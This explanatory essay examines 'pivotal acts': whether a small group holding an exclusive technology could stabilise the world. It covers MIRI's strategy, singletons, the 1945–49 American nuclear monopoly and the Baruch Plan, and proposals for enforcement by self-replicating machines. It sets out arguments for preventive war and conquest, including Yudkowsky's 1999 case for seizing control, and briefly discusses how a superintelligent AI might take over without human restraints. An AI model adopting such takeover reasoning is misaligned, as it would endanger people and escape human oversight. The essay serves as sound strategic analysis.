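# Pivotal acts: whether exclusive powerful technology could stabilise the world without superintelligence

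## What a pivotal act is and what a stable world would need

In research on long-term AI risk, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by preventing anyone from causing an existential catastrophe, which would kill humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Several writers have proposed that a small group could carry out a pivotal act if it alone held some very powerful technology. Proposed technologies include machines that copy themselves, human minds running on computers, and AI systems of deliberately limited ability.

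The proposal is that a few people with one exclusive technology could make the world safe without first building a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Most of its appeal is that it doesn't require a superintelligence first. MIRI believes nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, so a plan that starts by building one has to solve the hardest problem first and in a hurry. Using a weaker tool might let people put that problem off until they have time to work on it properly.

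### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's 2015 entry *Pivotal act*, on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict. Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded" because people have a motive to stretch it. Someone who has lost the argument that a project matters a great deal can usually find some chain of events by which it might matter a little.

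One of his examples is an AI so tightly confined that it can only establish whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. Switching it on would leave the world in as much danger as before. A supporter could argue that it would advance mathematics, which alignment researchers use, but mathematics has many other inputs.

Yudkowsky also compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

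Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters too, so launching an AI that wiped out humanity counted as a pivotal event, just as launching one that saved it did. Researchers had no crisp term for the good events alone, so they narrowed "pivotal" to those, kept "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones, and now call the two together "astronomically significant events". Ending the world is probably much easier than securing it, so an older estimate of how hard pivotal acts are means little unless the reader knows whether it counts catastrophes.

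### What counts, and the case of world government

Arbital's most developed example involves uploads. An upload is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, which could be copied and run faster than a biological brain. In the example, a restricted AI that can build molecular machinery but is barred from modelling human minds in detail constructs a brain scanner. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that one day outside gives each of them about 27 years of work. The act would not by itself save the world, since the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but it counts as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. The researchers would be the only uploads in existence and would have practically unlimited time to check their work, whereas without the act they would be racing everyone else at equal speed.

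Human enhancement counts as pivotal if it makes the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones, so a very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already clever would not qualify. Preventing the rise of every hostile superintelligence counts, and Yudkowsky adds that in the "nice case" the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) counts only if it gives its operators a direct route to one of these other results.

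Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, are not on the list. Yudkowsky excludes the cure and the proof because they do not resolve the alignment problem.

Apart from human enhancement, every potential pivotal act on Yudkowsky's list is a job for a limited general AI, one built with only the capabilities its task needs. A pivotal act without superintelligence may therefore still need advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks that most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities, and he points out that it is trivial to make an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for a pivotal act, such as Google Maps. The difficulty is finding a pivotal task narrow enough that an AI built only for that task would be much safer to build.

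He classes a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as "borderline". He does not explain why, but the card deck analogy suggests a reason. If the monitors caught every dangerous project for as long as necessary, the government would be a joker that keeps the aces from appearing. If they missed a few projects, or the government fell apart after a generation, it would only have slowed the dealing. Even a regime that worked perfectly would leave alignment unsolved, and it might keep out the red aces as well as the black.

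This borderline case deserves attention because most plans for a small group with an exclusive technology end up close to it, with one power watching everyone else and stopping certain kinds of work. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a similar arrangement. It would let states take "Protective Actions" against a country that was developing superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort and a review afterwards to guard against abuse. The draft gives this power to the signatories, whereas the pivotal-act proposals give it to whoever holds the technology.

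### Whether delay is enough, and whether the concept helps

People often use "pivotal act" for anything that would delay general AI by a few years or decades. The essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to this. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the concept said that a delay can qualify if someone also has a plan for turning the extra time into lasting safety. If a second project will succeed as long as humanity survives another six years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a project, the delay has to be extendable for as long as the work takes.

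A critic in the same discussion would rather drop the term "pivotal act". He thinks it draws a sharp line through a continuum of better and worse actions and encourages people to imagine heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, and a single dramatic intervention rarely contributes much. He also challenged his opponents to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. Similarly, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions, which would require more coordination but might involve less extreme risk.

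The defender replied that general AI destroys the world by default, that no smooth process leads from here to a good future, and that the general behaviour of complex systems is a poor guide to an event with no precedent. The last point is fair, but it also means that no precedent supports pivotal acts. The power-plant analogy has a weakness, because a plant has an operator with authority over every valve and the world's AI laboratories have no such operator. Somebody would have to acquire that authority before the layers of defence could be installed, and the dispute is largely about whether many modest steps could together establish it.

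### MIRI's chain of reasoning

MIRI (2017) explained where a pivotal act would fit in a larger story. It started from a good long-run future and asked, at each step, for the likeliest way that the result could come about:

1. For a good long-run future, humanity has to work out what such a future is, and it should not lock in an answer too early.
2. That requires a stable period in which people can gain the necessary knowledge and judgement, and solve alignment in full.
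3. A stable period requires an end to the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.
4. To end the acute risk period, somebody has to use a risk-mitigating technology.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have general AI systems, directed at particular tasks, develop it.
6. For that, somebody has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned general AI with no more capabilities than the job demands.

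The developers would need a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, along with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. They would also need to understand in detail how their system solves problems, so they would have to choose designs that allow this from early on. MIRI did not believe that any project in 2017 met all of its organisational conditions.

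*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two common misreadings. Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan, when it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought developers could skimp on safety as long as the system was weak. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer for safety and also to leave out every capability they did not need, because each one adds difficulty and another way to fail.

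The fourth and fifth steps matter most for the question of exclusive technologies. MIRI thought that several future technologies could end the acute risk period, but it focused on general AI because it expected general AI to arrive first. That forecast leaves open whether uploads or self-replicating machines would end the period if somebody had them. But if the forecast is right, those technologies will either arrive too late or be products of a general AI, in which case whoever builds them must already have made the AI safe enough to use.

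MIRI has since given up on the lower half of the chain. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, its leaders concluded by late 2020 that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 the organisation turned to campaigning for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all. They want humanity to pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter minds. MIRI's *Summary* of four possible courses for AI policy includes one in which the United States races to build superintelligence and then controls AI development worldwide, which is close to a pivotal act by a single state. MIRI rejects this course. According to *Announcing* (2026), its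 June newsletter, a global halt was the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The upper half of the chain still applies, because a halt is another way to end the acute risk period and begin a stable one.

### Singletons and strategic advantage

Once the danger had passed, the world might be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. Even a moral code could be a singleton if everyone followed and enforced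 it. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems of global coordination, including arms races. He thought that one might form after a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, if the leader used its superiority to stop others from catching up.

A lead of that size is a decisive strategic advantage, which means it is large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the era, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination also requires more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant power may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

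Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use an even stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. They also warn that rivals who fear such an advantage may attack before it exists.

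*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose many adherents believe that the first actor to build superintelligence could easily disable its opponents and forcibly stop all other AI programmes. Under the proposals for exclusive technology, that technology would have to provide a comparable advantage without superintelligence.

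Something less than superintelligence might be enough. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that an AI would need superhuman ability in only a few crucial fields, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, to take over the world. He meant this as a warning, but the same reasoning applies to a human group with a narrow but powerful tool.

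He also defines a weaker position, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, one that might kill ten million or more people. Anyone planning a pivotal act could mistake this for the stronger kind of advantage. A group that can kill ten million people can frighten governments, but it cannot necessarily make them all obey, and frightened governments may build the forbidden technology faster.

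### Four requirements

A plan for a small group to secure the world with one technology has to meet four requirements together.

The plan requires that nobody else has the technology. A rival who has it can resist the enforcer, or use it to cause the catastrophe that the enforcer wants to prevent. Being first is not always enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors with current systems but none over competitors only slightly behind.

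To stabilise the world, the holder of the technology must be able to compel everyone, including states with nuclear weapons. If even one capable state can safely refuse, it can carry on the forbidden work or shelter the people who do.

Detection means that the holder finds forbidden work wherever it happens. Overwhelming force is useless against a laboratory that nobody knows about, and one such laboratory could be enough to destabilise the world. World domination does not guarantee detection, since a government can rule a territory without knowing everything that happens there.

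The last requirement is durability. The arrangement has to last as long as the world needs it, because if it ends early the acute risk period resumes, probably with better technology in more hands. It also has to end once the world no longer needs it. A comment on *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* observes that if a system destroyed the world's AI chips, people would build more, so the system would have to keep going against their resistance. The comment adds that someone would eventually have to be able to turn the system off, or humanity would lose most of the value of its future.

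## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the only time a single state has held a weapon that might have let it stop every other state from acquiring the same weapon. It is the closest historical test of the four requirements, but an imperfect one, because the United States never tried to make its monopoly permanent.

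### The arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it looked from outside. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two weapons for 1945 and only 13 for 1947. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, each the midpoint between two consecutive figures in the department's table, rounded up where necessary. The two series therefore probably describe the same stockpile at different times of year.

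| Year | U.S. Department of Energy count | Explosive power (megatons of TNT) | Gartner count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

For comparison, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the peak, in 1967, at 31,255 warheads.

The armed forces could have used even fewer bombs than the low early stockpile numbers suggest. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that the military had no teams to assemble the few bombs for which it had parts. It adds that technical trouble threatened for a time to close at least part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium. Someone who was in the room when President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray".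 Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, more than twice what the country had in 1949.

Delivery was another weakness. The early bombs were so heavy that only the largest bombers could carry them, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 1948 the Air Force had about thirty B-29s adapted to carry them, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so the war plans relied on bases in places such as Britain and Egypt, which a Soviet advance might have threatened.

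### What the planners expected the bombs to achieve

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how an atomic offensive would affect the Soviet war effort. A committee of six officers answered in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assessed the current war plan, code-named TROJAN, which opened with about 30 days of attacks on 70 target areas. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery.

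On that generous assumption, the offensive would have cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, with oil refining hit hardest. It could have killed as many as 2.7 million people and injured another 4 million. The committee did not expect it to cause a surrender or weaken the Soviet leadership's control of the population. It expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda was right, and to fight harder. Soviet armies could still have advanced quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would have slowed them later. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but they thought nobody could make a firm estimate of the psychological effects.

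Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bombs used early in any war, since nothing else could do so much damage so fast. They studied a war started by the Soviet Union, in which bombing would support armies and navies. They did not examine whether a threat to bomb could have made Stalin give up his nuclear programme in peacetime. A threat can sometimes achieve what carrying it out would not, but their findings suggest that a Soviet leader who defied one could have expected to stay in power. As the plan stood in 1949, its opening phase would have killed fewer than the ten million people that Sotala uses to mark a major strategic advantage, the weaker kind of lead.

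### How long the monopoly would last

American policy depended partly on how long the monopoly would last, and the intelligence agencies badly overestimated this. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an American paper from 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts had little evidence, and they were misled by an accurate report that slow progress had seriously worried the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. The CIA repeated both dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

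The director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that an error of a "few months" hardly amounted to surprise. That defence works only if the earliest date counts as the forecast. Some members of Congress did not accept his argument, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

The United States had also tried to make the monopoly last by buying up the world's known uranium. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland scholar's study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes how this effort failed because there were deposits inside the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. Stalin had started his programme in 1943, before any monopoly existed, and spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, supplied it with information. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the design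 of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely for their first weapon. Estimates of the time saved by espionage range from one year to about five, but few people doubt that Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without it.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Some American officials knew that the monopoly would end and wanted to trade it for something lasting while they could. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee consulted a board led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which appeared that March.

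The consultants first considered, and rejected, the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. Uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors serve peaceful and military purposes almost equally well, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge the owner's intentions. Each country would also suspect its rivals of preparing to cheat, which would give it reason to prepare as well. The consultants also doubted that an agency that only did inspections could attract scientists good enough to notice a clever evasion.

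Their alternative divided nuclear work by how dangerous it was. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage everything that led directly towards a bomb, including uranium and thorium mining and the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. Countries could keep safer work, such as medical isotopes and small research reactors, under licence. The consultants also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would be useless in weapons without a long and visible effort to purify it. Denaturing works much less well for plutonium than they believed.

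International ownership would make detection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, a national uranium mine would be a violation in itself, and nobody would need to prove what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, which would keep its staff ahead of anyone trying to evade them.

The report relied on warning rather than force. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once. It would still need time to convert them to making bombs, and its rivals would have similar plants within reach. The report did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the plan was announced or when the Authority opened. The United States would stop at some later stage, which governments would have to negotiate.

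### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present an American plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority with control over dangerous work and the power to inspect and license the rest, but he added punishment for violations. Illegal possession of a bomb or of bomb material, seizure of the Authority's plants, and interference with its inspectors would become international crimes. Baruch told the delegates that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in such cases.

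Acheson thought this addition was a mistake. Punishing a great power meant war, whatever the voting rules were, so the clause gained little and made Soviet agreement less likely.

The order of events was just as contentious:

1. Governments would agree on the system of control and on the penalties for breaking it.
2. The Authority would begin work, with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium among its first tasks.
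3. Once control was operating effectively, the United States would stop making bombs.
4. It would then dispose of its existing bombs and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed this order. All countries would sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations by their own citizens. Talks on international control would continue in committee, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed periodic international inspection of mines and plants, but it still insisted on national ownership.

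Each side asked the other to give up its protection first. Under Baruch's plan, foreign officials would have mapped Soviet uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs and the means to deliver them. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States without bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by the middle of 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock.

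A better sequence might not have saved the talks. The Office of Net Assessment study notes that Stalin's closed state had reason to fear international managers on its territory, and that he was determined to have the bomb in any case. The study also treats the Soviet complaint as a serious one. If the agreement had collapsed, every country would have raced to build weapons, and the United States would probably have won because only it had built them before. The plan could therefore have formally ended the American monopoly while preserving the American advantage in any later race.

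### The case for using the threat

A more aggressive proposal was to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted control. A war in 1947 or 1948 would have destroyed a number of Soviet cities, while one fought after both sides had large arsenals could destroy most of the cities on two continents. Supporters argued that if a threat could prevent the later war, it was worth making even if there was a real chance of having to carry it out.

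The best-known advocate was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He set out the idea in the Glasgow newspaper *Forward* on 18 August 1945, within two weeks of Hiroshima. He wrote that the United States could insist on disarmament everywhere except among its close allies, and that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He did not expect the US government to do it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of October 1946, he argued that Russia's refusal to join an international government would lead to war sooner or later, and that it was "therefore wise to use any degree of pressure that may be necessary".

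Russell was most explicit in a talk to the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947. He wanted an alliance strong enough to offer Russia membership on fixed terms and to add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought Russia would probably give in. He was mainly proposing an ultimatum, though he accepted the war that might follow. He later denied having held such views, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had held them and did not repent.

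Russell's change of mind after 1949 may not have been hypocritical. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of a book on the period by the political scientist George Quester, explains that Russell's main aim was to make a nuclear war between two armed sides impossible. A threat might have served that aim before 1949, but afterwards the same threat could have started the war he feared.

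Others besides Russell at times favoured a threat or an attack, including Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and several American generals. General Orvil Anderson lectured on the subject as head of the Air War College. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners and influenced their work, though they often wrote about it cryptically because striking first went against a strong national ideal.

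### Why the United States held back

Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) argues, according to Blackwell's summary, that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment study considers several other explanations, finds that each accounts for only part of the case, and reaches the same conclusion.

One explanation is that Washington thought it had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. But the common forecasts gave it only several years, and governments have treated similar forecasts about other countries' programmes as urgent. Another explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. That was partly a choice, since the Truman administration could have put more resources into production after the war. The stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, which supports the study's point that the shortage was partly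 a choice. Western armies were also weak, partly because governments were relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet army, but that reliance gave them even more reason to preserve the monopoly.

The study is less convincing when it argues that bombing could have forced a Soviet surrender. It points out that Japan surrendered after two bombs and that Stalin privately feared the American arsenal. But Japan had already lost its navy and most of its empire, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. In 1949 the Soviet Union had the strongest army in Europe, and Harmon and colleagues expected it to fight on after losing far more than two cities. Moral aversion may explain why so few officials considered an ultimatum. If they had considered one, the military odds would have given them another reason to reject it.

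It is still unclear whether they were right to refuse. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and if that continues, a preventive war would have killed millions of people for nothing. The Office of Net Assessment study adds that if nuclear weapons destroy more cities, the case for having acted in the 1940s will look much stronger. A long peace is weak evidence that the risk was small, because people can only look back on the episode if the worst did not happen.

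### Bostrom's reading

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses the episode when asking whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or could have built one. It could have expanded its arsenal at full speed and threatened to destroy any rival programme. It could also have bargained for a strong world government with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons, and he sees the Baruch Plan as a version of this gentler approach.

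He then lists what might restrain a human organisation in that position. States rarely stake everything they have on a small chance of ruling the world. People follow moral rules and often settle for a good enough result. They are unsure what their power can do, they have to worry about internal opposition, and a takeover would kill people and cost money. A superintelligent AI might lack most of these restraints. Its goals might make every extra resource worth having, and it would not need to hold together a coalition with different interests.

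Most of that contrast does not help a plan that avoids superintelligence, because a government or company with an exclusive technology would still be run by people. The point about the harm a first strike would do still applies. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. Such a strike would be far more tempting than an atomic one. If the country then set up a fair and representative world government, he is not sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection. The atomic precedent is therefore a guide to how a small group of people would behave mainly if their technology is as deadly as the bomb was. A less harmful technology would remove one of the main reasons for restraint, whether or not its holders meant well.

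### The four requirements

The American monopoly lasted four years. Stolen secrets shortened it, but it ended mainly because the United States did not stop the Soviet Union, a capable rival that was already working on a bomb. The United States relied on secrecy and control of raw materials, which could only delay the Soviet program.

The United States became more able to coerce other countries as its nuclear monopoly neared its end. In 1946, three years before the first Soviet bomb, it had nine weapons and could barely assemble them. By 1949 it had 170, but the Soviet bomb was almost ready. With faster production, the United States might have had both a large arsenal and no nuclear rival for a time, perhaps in 1947 and 1948. Even then, the Soviet army would have been within reach of Western Europe.

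The United States could detect nuclear explosions well but was poor at detecting the work that led up to them. A weather plane carrying air filters picked up traces of the Soviet test on 3 September 1949, five days after it happened, when the forbidden work was already finished. Stalin had not known that such a detection system existed. To catch the work earlier, the United States would have needed people at Soviet mines and reactors. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed this, but Stalin refused.

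Durability is harder to judge because the United States never built an enforcement system. Blackwell quotes Quester's view that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons. Scientists in the Soviet Union, Britain and elsewhere would still have known how to build a bomb. The United States would have had to inspect or occupy an enormous hostile country for decades and be ready to attack again, and American voters would have had to keep supporting this through successive elections. Russell wanted a world government to take over the task, but nobody had a plan for getting from an American ultimatum to a government that the defeated countries would accept.

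## Proposals to enforce order with self-replicating machines

In the late 1940s the United States had the only atomic bombs, but it could not make many of them quickly. A self-replicating machine, which copies itself from raw materials or supplied parts, might free its owner from that limit. The number of machines would keep doubling until the owner ran short of materials or energy. Most writers on the subject have in mind molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which programmed machines would position molecules to build products, including more factories. Nobody has built such a factory, but people have argued since the 1980s about what its first owner should do with it.

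### Drexler's leading force

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularised nanotechnology, assumes that one "leading force" will be the first to build molecular machines he calls "assemblers". Drexler expects one or more governments to control this force, because assemblers would matter so much in war. He addressed his advice to the democracies, which he thought led in software and biotechnology. Even his own circle did not treat that lead as secure. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, from a 1991 book he co-wrote, describes a hypothetical future in which Japan leads in nanotechnology, followed by Europe and then the United States.

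A well-meaning leading force would still face a dangerous period, because harmful replicators would become possible before the defences against them were ready. A harmful replicator is much easier to design than a defence against one, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system, and the defences would also have to be made with assemblers.

Drexler proposes several ways to get through this period. To prevent accidents, engineers could build replicators that cannot survive outside the laboratory. A counter could stop them after a fixed number of copies, or they could depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. He worries more about theft, because thieves, unlike replicators, are intelligent. He proposes to deter thieves by giving away most of what they would want.

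Ordinary users would get "limited assemblers", which make only the products their designers programmed them to make. These could supply cheap houses, cars and computers, but not weapons or unrestricted assemblers. Scientists and engineers, who need more freedom, would get "sealed assembler laboratories". Each would be about the size of a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a human hair, and would destroy its contents if anyone broke in. Users could try out any design inside the laboratory, and information could leave it, but machines could not. After a public review, limited assemblers could produce the useful designs.

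The leading force could also destroy its records of how it made the first crude assemblers, which would force everyone else to repeat the work. Drexler admitted that these measures would only delay others, because some people want power and will eventually succeed on their own. Stopping them permanently would take "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale". He thought that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the technology itself, and he doubted that people could stay vigilant forever.

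### Domination or defence

For lasting protection, Drexler relies on "active shields", automated systems that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. A shield should protect people without threatening anyone. He compares it to a missile defence that fires at any mass launch by either side and is not under any general's day-to-day command. Other governments could inspect its design and construction to confirm what it would not do. Engineers would develop shields by staging contests between attacking and defending machines in sealed laboratories, and later test the best ones in space.

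He also considers and rejects using the lead to conquer the world and suppress the technology. Military strength does not reveal hidden laboratories, so the conqueror would have to occupy hostile countries that had nuclear weapons. It would then also have to suppress its own research and monitor the whole planet constantly. If it missed something, the threat would emerge in a world where nobody had been allowed to work openly on shields.

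Drexler's alternative is closer to domination than it first appears. He expects shields to work partly because they would face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. That is true only if no rival state is openly building an arsenal. If the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, Drexler writes, the leading force will probably "use its strength to ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". In the next chapter he advises the democracies not to threaten any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how they could follow that advice while keeping opponents from catching up, since a government forbidden to develop the most important technology of its time has already lost some of that control.

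The shields also depend on very capable AI. Drexler imagines automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers, so that a one-year lead yields a million years of design work. He thinks such a system need not resemble a person, and suggests that it might consist of many simple programs trading services with one another. It would still be vastly superhuman at engineering, and its operators would have to trust it to design defences that they could not fully check. It is therefore unclear whether a plan that needs this system avoids the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

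### The 1999 exchange

In September 1999, when he was nineteen and had not yet co-founded MIRI, Yudkowsky defended conquest on a mailing list about future technology. He opened the discussion with a message, *Principle of Nonsuppression*, arguing that banning research on a dangerous technology does more harm than good because it leaves the field to renegade states and criminals. Another member replied that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been an excellent idea. Yudkowsky agreed, and distinguished between stopping people from inventing something and stopping an existing weapon from spreading.

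He then applied this to Zyvex, a small American company that hoped to develop molecular manufacturing. Once it succeeded, Yudkowsky wrote, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if the "good guys" kept declining to take over whenever a powerful new weapon appeared, a bad guy would sooner or later get one first.

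The next day Yudkowsky explained why he thought nanotechnology differed from ordinary weapons. People who all have the means to use violence can live together fairly safely, because they can gang up on anyone who attacks first. With nanotechnology, the first attacker might wipe out everyone else, leaving nobody to retaliate. If the technology kept spreading, it would eventually reach someone willing to hold the world hostage. He concluded that the first owner had a duty to stop it from spreading "by any means necessary".

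This was an early view, and even then conquest was his second choice. He wanted to build AI first, which he believed would make global surveillance unnecessary. He said the only power over others that interested him was the ability to keep them from using nanotechnology. By 2008 he was writing that he disliked the ideas of a world government with an unbeatable advantage and of surveillance everywhere, though he accepted that either would change the situation dramatically.

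Yudkowsky also doubted that the plan would work, because he did not expect Zyvex to have the resources for the "matter programming" (designing what the machines should build) that conquest would require. He thought the first owner would need fairly good AI and a lot of software written in advance to get the full technology, and would probably have neither. He therefore feared slow progress more than fast progress. A slow start would give other countries time to acquire the technology before anyone was strong enough to stop them.

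Mark (1999), a list member whose employer designed computer chips, called the idea of a takeover within days "blatantly absurd" and accused Yudkowsky of being willing to destroy the Earth in a nanotechnology war to prevent one. He wrote that software always lagged far behind hardware, and that programmers were only beginning to use features that his company's chips had contained for years. Yudkowsky conceded that the state of software was "simply hideous". Their agreement that software was the main obstacle counts against conquest, because if the software takes years, the first owner would have to attack before it could be sure of winning, or wait while its rivals caught up.

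The member who had brought up nuclear weapons, den Otter (1999), criticised the plan on political grounds. He thought a war against the Soviet Union in 1945 would have ended in nuclear catastrophe. If the United States had won, it would have faced uprisings across an occupied world and would eventually have used atomic bombs against them. He did not trust any country with absolute power, and he pointed out that building a lasting empire is much harder than ruining the world. He added that if Zyvex used its machines to build an AI that could win, the conqueror would be the AI rather than Zyvex.

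### A factory that supplies itself

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008 in *Total Nano Domination*, an essay in his long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI later published the debate as a book. By then he was asking whether a small group could get far enough ahead to take over, and he was much less sure of the answer.

His argument for a takeover starts from the way businesses depend on one another. A company that invents better tools for writing software still has to buy its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and it cannot make either better or cheaper. Its improvements therefore speed up only its own part of the work. A molecular factory that could make solar cells and collect atoms from its surroundings would supply its own energy and parts. Each improvement would then carry over to the next generation of factories, which would produce further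 improvements faster. A group with such a factory could grow at its own pace, however slowly the rest of the economy grew. It would also be largely immune to trade sanctions, one way other countries might try to stop it.

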